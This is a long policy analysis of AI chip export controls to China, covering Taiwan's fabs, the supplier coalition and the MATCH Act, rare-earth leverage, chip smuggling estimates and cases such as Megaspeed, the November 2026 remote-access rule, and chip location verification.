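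An article in *Lawfare* argues that cutting China off from Taiwan's leading-edge chips could turn the shield into a target. If China can't buy the accelerators made in Taiwan, it loses none by stopping their production, while the United States loses nearly all of its new supply. Chinese leaders would be most tempted to stop production if they expected American AI to give the United States a lasting military advantage and thought they had little time to prevent it.

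The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the shield exists, because it thinks China cares more about keeping unification possible than about the economic damage. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) rejects the claim that Taiwan's chips give the United States a reason to defend it. If these skeptics are right, the chip factories provided little deterrence for export controls to remove.

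Losing AI chips was also only part of the harm China would suffer from a war. China still buys many other chips from Taiwan, and Bloomberg made its estimate of an 11 percent fall in Chinese output more than three years after the controls on AI chips began. The controls therefore probably reduce the harm to China from an attack only slightly in absolute terms. The relative effect is larger and harder to dismiss, because the controls ensure that stopping TSMC would hurt American AI developers far more than Chinese ones.

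Chip policy could instead preserve China's dependence. Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers a "jet-engine strategy", which would restrict the tools and subsystems for making chips rather than finished chips. China would then keep buying chips and have more to lose from a war. Pottinger acknowledges that it could be costly for American companies. The strategy also conflicts with the aim of denying China compute, because the chips that would give China the most to lose are the ones that would most help it catch up in AI.

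### What the factories abroad change

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plan has grown to 12 factories and a research center. The sites that could make advanced AI chips are at very different stages.

| Site | Product or process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first factory | 4 nm | In production |
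| Arizona, second factory | 3 nm | Production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona, third factory | 2 nm or finer | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Japan, first factory | Image sensors and other older types of chip | In production |
| Japan, second factory | 3 nm | Production planned for 2028 |
| Germany | Car and industrial chips | Under construction |

The German factory and the first Japanese one do almost nothing to protect the supply of accelerators. The Arizona site does more, but its wafers still go back to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan were lost, nobody could immediately turn Arizona's processors into working accelerators. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona and to work with outside companies in the meantime.

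TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 new factories in the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, but Taiwan's government has said it would be impossible to move 40 percent of its chip capacity to the United States. Taiwan also requires overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind those at home. TSMC expects to be making 1.6 nm chips in Taiwan when its second Arizona factory starts making 3 nm chips. Until well into the 2030s, Arizona will probably be a partial backup, able to supply the most important users but not the whole industry.

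Each new factory that TSMC builds in the United States also shifts some control toward Washington. In Arizona, the US government can regulate production directly, without relying on a rule about foreign-made products, and could order a factory to favor military customers in an emergency. Taiwan would have less bargaining power. Modern Diplomacy's *The ‘Silicon Drain’* (2025) warns that Beijing might conclude that Washington had less reason to fight for the island. But TSMC would still own the factories, and the research that keeps them competitive would remain mostly in Taiwan, so for now the two governments would share control of the chokepoint.

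### A year without Taiwanese chips

Suppose that Taiwan's output stopped in 2027 and that the United States then had six times as much AI compute as Chinese firms could use, as in Rhodium Group's scenario with looser enforcement. If the Chinese stock is 100 units, the American stock is 600. For illustration, suppose also that the American stock would normally double in a year and that China would add 50 units from its own factories.

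| After one year | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 1,200 | 150 | 8 to 1 |
| Taiwan stops, but Arizona's chips can be packaged elsewhere | 660 | 150 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Taiwan stops, and Arizona's chips can't be packaged | 600 | 150 | 4 to 1 |

American data centers would still hold about four-fifths of the two countries' compute, most of it controlled by a few large cloud companies. But the American lead would be half what it would have been otherwise. A war might also cut China's own chip production by depriving it of foreign materials, which would leave the ratio of American to Chinese compute closer to 6 to 1.

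Inspectors would find it easier to count accelerators, because hardly any new ones would appear and most of the old ones would sit in large, known data centers. The American government could cover most of the remaining stock by regulating a few companies. It would have much less influence abroad, because it could no longer offer new chips in exchange for inspections or threaten to withhold them. Smuggling used chips would also become more profitable as their price rose. Developers would put more effort into algorithms that need less compute, and chip controls can't restrict algorithms.

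The cause of the stoppage would matter as much as its length. After an earthquake, governments might agree to ration the remaining chips and help Taiwan rebuild. During a war, they would probably take compute for their armed forces and refuse to let a rival's inspectors examine it.

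## Whether chip suppliers and their governments hold together

The chip supply chain depends on South Korea's memory makers and Japan's photoresist suppliers as well as on Nvidia, ASML and TSMC. Keeping advanced chips from China requires all these companies to turn down Chinese orders. Using chips to govern AI would also require them to accept rules that bind their best customers.

### What the suppliers give up

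Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that export controls had cut the company's share of Chinese sales from almost 95 percent to 50 percent, according to *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"* (Croucher, 2026). Huang called the controls a failure.

Losing sales in China has hardly slowed Nvidia down. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) summarizes a filing in which Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter without counting on any sales of data-center chips to China. As long as TSMC can't keep up with demand, Nvidia can sell the accelerators it may not sell in China to other buyers. China therefore matters to Nvidia mostly for its future business. A Chinese developer that builds on Nvidia's hardware and software finds it expensive to switch, while one that buys from Huawei helps fund a competitor that may later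 sell to the rest of the world.

ASML still sells a lot to China, but its dependence is falling. China accounted for 33 percent of the company's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026) reports that ASML expects the share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026, and that its third-quarter profit still more than doubled from a year earlier, to €5 billion.

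Japanese toolmakers are more exposed to China. Tokyo Electron, which makes the machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop the pattern, earned roughly 40 percent of its revenue there in the year to March 2025. Korea's memory makers face American restrictions on both their sales to China and their factories there. In December 2024 the United States barred exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large factories in China that make ordinary memory with American equipment. The US government used to give these factories standing permission to import that equipment, but switched to annual approval for 2026, so it can now threaten to withhold approval each year.

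The AI boom has made chip controls easier to bear. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and orders from American data centers have since replaced much of the business suppliers lost. Nobody knows how the coalition would behave in a slump, when China would be the obvious place to sell unwanted chips and machines.

### American policy on Nvidia's sales, 2022 to 2026

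The October 2022 rules restricted an AI chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the data connections on these chips and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

In October 2023 the United States dropped the connection limit and began judging chips only by their processing power, both in total and relative to their size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but more and faster memory. This made it weak for training models but quite good for running them. American officials had faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. James Lewis, a former US official writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls that buyers got around an earlier performance threshold by combining weaker chips, and that officials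 had to keep raising it as ordinary chips improved.

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales. It reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the aim was to sell China enough that "their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Croucher reports that Chinese regulators, apparently insulted, then pressed companies to stop ordering the chip.

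In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed, in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. China again held back. Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government had restricted purchases the United States had approved, and that H200 shipments made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in one quarter. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said that the more influential people in Beijing want to wean the country off Nvidia altogether.

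#### The dispute inside the administration

By 2026 two members of the cabinet openly disagreed over these sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to deny China advanced chips, while Lutnick, like Huang, wanted China to depend on American ones. Dependence would give the United States bargaining power, but a threat to stop selling works only if the buyer can't get the chips elsewhere and hasn't prepared for a cutoff. Chinese firms could already get restricted chips through intermediaries, and their government began discouraging purchases as soon as Lutnick described the plan. The H20 and H200 sales gave the United States very little of the bargaining power that was supposed to justify them.

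Enforcement became the main point of dispute. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials could not agree on whether this closed a gap or restated an existing rule.

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against suspected smuggling in May, in August and on November 5, and that each time Lutnick's Commerce Department failed to carry it out. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that the measures would start a trade war with China. After everyone had left the Oval Office, he offered to "develop some options and come back". The account relies on six unnamed sources, and those it quotes are hostile to Lutnick. A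 Commerce Department spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. But Bessent also complained publicly that several departments had wanted to act and "Commerce has the pen".

A scandal broke the deadlock. Huang resigned on November 12 after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies doing so. Four days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' use of American chips in foreign data centers. The department stated in the rule that it had written it at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, said this unusual wording suggested that the department had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Within hours Trump told reporters that he understood both sides and did not want a "blow-up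 with China".

Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23 under pressure from Trump, but this has not so far led to a return to looser controls. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same day. Nvidia's board had already set up a committee on national security and export controls, and it created the post of chief compliance officer. Tatlow (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security*, expects the extra scrutiny to hurt Chinese AI developers. Members of both parties in Congress responded to his return by demanding tighter controls, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026).

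American policy on finished chips has changed direction several times in four years. The latest change owed much to chance, because the rule might well have stayed on Lutnick's desk without the scandal.

### The allies and the MATCH Act

Policy on chipmaking equipment has been much steadier. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow American restrictions. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines in September. Both governments acted under American pressure but kept the right to decide each license themselves.

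The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would largely take that right away. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule, which it also uses on Taiwan's factories. The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers.

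The servicing ban could hurt Chinese chipmakers more than a ban on sales. IO+ reports that China's two main memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. ASML's finance chief estimates that a full servicing ban could cost the company 14 to 15 percent of its revenue. The ban would also be hard to repeat, because Chinese engineers would have to learn to maintain the machines themselves and would then no longer need ASML's service.

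The Dutch government has fought the bill all year. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that by June Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period. In November Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on December 2, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports that he is now appealing directly to Congress. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, supports him. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Šefčovič as saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The quarrel is real, although People's Daily Online, as a Chinese state outlet,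 has an obvious interest in publicizing it.

These protests may not matter much. Supporters have attached the bill to the annual defense budget, and Congress will probably vote on it in mid-December. The Dutch news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), considers the bill almost certain to pass as long as it stays attached. Sjoerdsma thinks the outcome is still open but says the cabinet is preparing for the bill.

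Europeans object partly to who bears the cost of export controls. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, point out that the United States wants ASML to give up its Chinese customers while still letting Nvidia sell chips there. Toshiba had a similar grievance in the 1980s, when it learned that French competitors were ignoring the CoCom embargo. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that allies can't plan around a policy that keeps changing. Trump scrapped Biden's worldwide chip licensing plan in May 2025 and then relaxed the controls on Nvidia's H200, while Congress pushed to tighten them, a result the article calls the worst of both worlds.

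The criticism is fair for finished chips, because allies could hardly predict from one year to the next what the United States would allow. It applies less to lithography. The Dutch aren't asking to sell EUV machines to China, and Jetten argues that the existing agreements are strict enough. The two governments disagree mainly about who decides, but also about older machines and servicing.

American law can hold the coalition together even when its members are unhappy, which CoCom could not do. ASML can't simply defy the United States, because its EUV light sources come from its American subsidiary. Over time, though, foreign companies and governments may replace American parts to escape American controls. Lewis describes how the United States blocked satellite exports to China in the late 1990s, including European satellites with American parts. European governments then funded their own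 component industry, and manufacturers began advertising satellites as free of American controls. Nearly all of Lewis's examples are failures, so they can't show how often such controls backfire, and an EUV light source is far harder to replace than most satellite parts. But a company that loses a fifth of its sales because of a foreign law has good reason to look for substitutes.

### What China can withhold

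China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and other products. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to stop production lines.

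The United States retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after China agreed to speed up its rare-earth licenses. The H20 reversal followed less than two weeks later, and Lutnick said it was part of the same negotiations.

A second round came in the fall. On September 29 the United States extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a company already on it, which would have added thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its list and claimed the right to require licenses for foreign products that contained even traces of Chinese material. This claim worked like the American foreign direct product rule, and it specifically covered uses in advanced chips. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, China suspended its October rules and the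 United States suspended its ownership rule, both for a year.

In these negotiations, China mostly won relief from recent measures. The software restriction was about five weeks old when the United States dropped it, the H20 license requirement was three months old, and the ownership rule had been in force for about a month. China did not get EUV machines or Nvidia's best accelerators. Its leverage from rare earths seems to have been enough to reverse new measures and make officials hesitate before adding others, but not to remove the main limits. The H200 decision in December is a possible exception, since the 2023 rules had covered that chip, but Nvidia's hard lobbying explains that decision at least as well as rare earths do.

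Fear of retaliation also affects measures that never become law. Lutnick's warning of a trade war and Trump's worry about a "blow-up" helped delay the 2026 restrictions for months. When the rule came out, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it economic coercion and promised to do "what is necessary". In April the Chinese government had given itself new legal powers to punish compliance with such foreign rules. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying the MATCH Act.

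China has used a similar threat against the Netherlands. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, in the fall of 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants. European carmakers began to run short of simple chips that cost a few cents each, and in November the Dutch government suspended its order. A small ally can't hold out as long as the United States, and lithography can't be controlled without ASML's cooperation.

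China's leverage from rare earths also declines over time. Other countries have deposits, and each embargo makes it easier to fund mines and refineries outside China. For the next several years, though, new refineries will probably be too few to remove the threat.

### Is the coalition loosening?

On one reading of this history, commercial interest weakens the controls. Nvidia designed a new chip to comply with each limit, and its chief executive persuaded a US president to let it sell better ones. The US government took a share of the revenue, so it now profits from granting licenses. ASML sold older machines in China in record numbers while it waited for tighter rules, and the Dutch government defends what remains of that business.

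On the other reading, the most important limits have survived for years under two presidents with very different views of trade, and 2026 brought more restrictions. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) argue in *No Red Flags* that the old situation will not return even with Huang back in charge. They cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have paused loans for related data centers.

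| Limit on sales to China | Start | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 2019 | No exceptions |
| Better immersion DUV machines | 2023 | Extended in 2024; the MATCH Act would go much further |
| Nvidia's best accelerators | 2022 | Tightened in 2023 and still in force |
| Nvidia's second-best accelerators | 2023 | H20 banned and allowed again in 2025; H200 allowed since December 2025 |
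| American chips rented abroad | 2026 | In force for less than a month |

The two readings differ partly because they compare the limit to different things. The limit has held relative to the best chip on the market, since the H200 is two generations older than Vera Rubin, which Nvidia is now shipping. But it has loosened considerably relative to a fixed level of performance, because the H200 is better than the H100, which the United States thought too dangerous to sell in 2022. This loosening came from licensing decisions rather than smuggling.

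The evidence that suppliers and their governments will stay united is much stronger for chipmaking machines than for chips. The ban on EUV lithography machines has lasted seven years, and the Dutch government accepts it. The latest tightening of chip controls, in November 2026, is only a few weeks old, and the United States reversed its policy on the H20 chip within three months in 2025. A new trade deal could undo the latest rule just as quickly. Lithography controls are more likely to last partly because only one company has to comply.

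Bessent's side wants to preserve the American lead, Lutnick's wants Chinese customers, and the Dutch government wants to make its own decisions. None of these aims requires limiting what AI developers may build. When the United States traded chip access, it asked for revenue and rare earths in return.

Restraining their other customers would also cost the suppliers far more than giving up China. Nvidia sold about $17 billion worth of products in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If a limit on AI development reduced its worldwide orders by a tenth, it would lose about $13 billion in sales every quarter at the rate it now forecasts. ASML, TSMC and the memory makers depend on the same data centers as Nvidia. The suppliers have been able to give up Chinese orders because American developers are spending so much, and a limit on AI development would slow those developers down.

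## Smuggled and rented chips

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best accelerators can still get them from smugglers or rent them in another country. Smuggling breaks American law and moves the chips to places where no foreign official can count them. Rented chips stay in a data center in, say, Malaysia, where the operator knows the customer and can cut off access. Renting was also largely legal until November 2026, so a figure that combines smuggled and rented chips makes enforcement look worse than it was.

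### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that leave a country. A customer who sends data to a remote computer and gets results back receives no controlled item. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted this reading in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that export rules don't cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

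To own the chips, however, a company with a Chinese parent needed a license wherever it was located. Tech Times reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, without a license.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023, Erich Grunewald, Tim Fist and co-authors warned that smuggling, then small, could grow enough to matter for training frontier models. They proposed measures including a chip registry and license requirements for risky third countries. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied heavily on press accounts of individual deals.

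SemiAnalysis has since published a much larger figure. On December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues repeated the firm's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. For years, SemiAnalysis has tracked far more accelerators leaving factories than it can find in data centers outside China. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses, unfinished buildings or unreported data centers. Most of the underlying data is private, and SemiAnalysis sells it to subscribers.

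#### The argument from trade statistics

The public part of the case compares two sets of customs records. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan lists an export to Malaysia and China lists an import from Taiwan. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

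This gap shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not that they contain restricted chips, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. They conclude that many of the units must be AI hardware, because ordinary servers cost far less. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers sent to the United States.

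The price evidence is fairly strong, though it doesn't show that every expensive server was illegal. In 2026 Nvidia could lawfully sell H200s to China under license, and a server with eight of them also costs several hundred thousand dollars. But those sales were under 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in one quarter, or at most about $1 billion, which is too little to explain most of the trade. The comparison with the United States is weaker, because a higher average price suggests that AI servers make up a larger share of the shipments, not that there are more of them.

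Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight accelerators per server, that would buy about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 accelerators. These would need roughly 330 to 480 megawatts, depending on the accelerator model, so the public statistics account for between a fifth and a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

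#### From gigawatts to chips

The roughly 25 megawatts that 20,000 H100s draw before cooling come to 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Adding a fifth for cooling and electrical losses gives 1.5 kilowatts:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts per chip = 1,000,000 chips

The result depends on which chips the smugglers moved. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's large server racks needs about 2.2 kilowatts on the same basis but has the processing power of about two and a half H100s. If all the smuggled chips were of this type, there would be only about 680,000 of them, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s.

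| Estimate | What it covers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2025 | Smuggling in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand; median 140,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues, customs data | Shipments through Southeast Asia in 2026 | About 220,000, converted from $11 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | All restricted Nvidia chips in China | About 1,000,000, converted from 1.5 gigawatts |

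A million smuggled H100-class chips would be a large addition to China's lawful supply. Nvidia sold about $17 billion worth of products there in its fiscal year 2025. If Chinese customers had spent all of it on H20s at $12,000 each, near the low end of reported prices, they would have received 1.4 million chips. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's processing speed, so those chips would match only about 210,000 H100s. The smuggled chips would therefore provide nearly five times as much processing power as that year's lawful sales. China also has Nvidia chips bought before the controls and its own chips.

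The same million chips are few compared with the American stock. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips together had the processing power of more than 15 million H100s. If three-quarters of that was in the United States, American data centers had the equivalent of at least 11 million H100s, and they have added many more since. The smuggled chips would then be less than a tenth of the American total. How much smuggling matters for the balance of compute therefore depends on which country's stock it is compared with. In Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2027, the American lead is 6 times in one and 12 times in the other. The difference implies that smuggling, renting and H200 sales together would roughly double the compute Chinese firms can use.

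### Megaspeed

Outsiders have tried for two years to establish whether Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of Nvidia's recent scandal, smuggled chips or only rented them out. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*, Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state, and quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed chief executive, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia.

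Journalists found reasons to suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, but no proof. For *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, The New York Times visited sites in four countries, including a nearly empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront near Kuala Lumpur. It found that Megaspeed had sent chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal. Bloomberg found that the number of chips Megaspeed had imported didn't match the data centers it had. But it found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia replied that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centers several times and accounted for every chip. Both accounts could be right only if Megaspeed had data center capacity that Bloomberg didn't find.

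The official investigations haven't settled the matter either. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. Singapore started its own in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases, as Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Huang with those offenses but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed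 probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police are still investigating the company and six other people.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count would be the most useful evidence in the case, though a count made in late 2026 can't show where every chip was in 2024.

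Jensen Huang told Congress in a written statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). But he no longer denies that others have done so. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told senators on December 3 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His defense is that Nvidia obeyed the rules and didn't know about the smuggling. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia.

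Nvidia's ignorance of where its chips end up is somewhat plausible, because it sells many of them to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro. These companies sell the finished servers to data centers, sometimes through intermediaries. But by late 2024, Nvidia was worried enough to ask both companies to check whether customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025).

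### The Super Micro prosecution

The largest smuggling case in court involves one of those server makers. In 2026, US prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro of working with a Southeast Asian company and a changing group of brokers to send restricted servers to China. They also allege that the conspirators set up dummy servers to deceive auditors after the real ones were gone. If that is true, even a site visit can miss smuggling unless inspectors check that each machine works and contains the right chips.

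Prosecutors did not name the Southeast Asian company, but Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified it as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI program. Investigators reportedly suspect the firm of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba was allegedly one of several end customers. Those details come from unnamed sources, and the accusations against the co-founder are unproven.

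Court cases provide firmer evidence of smaller schemes. The owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said that members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of total smuggling, since it depends on how many investigators the government employs and where they look.

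### The rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced the rule that ended most lawful renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (RIN 0694-AK50) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication three days later, before the public had commented on it. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if they know that it will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Officials will judge applications case by case, so renting is not banned outright.

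The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" begins at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Chinese developers could still rent a few hundred accelerators at each of several unconnected sites, which would be useful for running models, but no single site would have nearly enough to train a frontier model.

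The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users on a social network. This exemption will be hard to police because the same accelerators can recommend videos or train a language model, and a data center operator can't easily tell which a customer is doing.

Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also needs a license, whoever the customer is. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American-owned companies are exempt if the government receives regular reports, which must be monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon or Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia while officials get a running record of the chips that arrive.

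The rule requires exporters, data center operators and foreign chip manufacturers to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. It also gives chip designers in the affected countries fewer ways to convince a manufacturer that a processor isn't a controlled AI chip. Private companies now help the few officials who check shipments abroad, but a company that profits from a sale may not look hard for reasons to refuse it.

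Data centers that were already renting significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on operators who want to buy the next generation of American chips, but much less on those that already have all the chips they need. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule makes contestable claims about the legality of earlier rentals, so operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may have to defend deals they thought were lawful.

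The first effects came within weeks. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't ship servers already on order, and data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Washington has also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves a large gap. Congress could change that, and they expect further legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access directly under export-control law. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026.

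### Checking a chip's location

Neither licenses nor customer checks show where a chip is a year after its sale. Location verification would let a supplier test this remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

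greatest possible distance = 200 kilometers × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China.

The test is better at clearing an honest owner than at finding a smuggled chip. Network congestion might explain a slow response, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip so that it never responds, leaving the supplier unable to tell whether it is in China, in storage or broken. An attacker who extracted the secret key could also put it in a device in Singapore that responds in the chip's place. Even a perfect test wouldn't show who was renting the chip or what they were doing with it.

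Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. It would require location verification on controlled AI chips before export and oblige exporters to report chips found outside their authorized locations. Nvidia has resisted mandatory tracking, but in December 2025 it said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Because it is voluntary, the software mainly covers customers who follow the export rules. But mandatory verification could drive away lawful Chinese buyers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking features.

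### Why missing chips matter for inspection

Smuggled chips can be a serious problem for visibility even when they make up a small share of the world's compute. Suppose governments agreed to limit frontier training and tried to enforce the limit by counting chips. They could start with factory records, subtract broken chips and compare the result with what inspectors found, much as the IAEA does with plutonium. If a million chips were missing out of 15 million, the gap would be only about 7 percent. But a frontier training run may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the missing chips would be enough for at least ten secret runs.

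Inspectors could also look for unexplained power use, since a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs well over 100 megawatts. That would help them find an undeclared data center, but not smuggled chips installed next to lawful ones in a building they already knew about. Even if China wanted to comply, declaring the smuggled chips would expose the companies that bought them and the people who supplied them, while omitting them would make its first declaration false. An agreement might therefore need an amnesty for smuggled chips, which would reward the smuggling.

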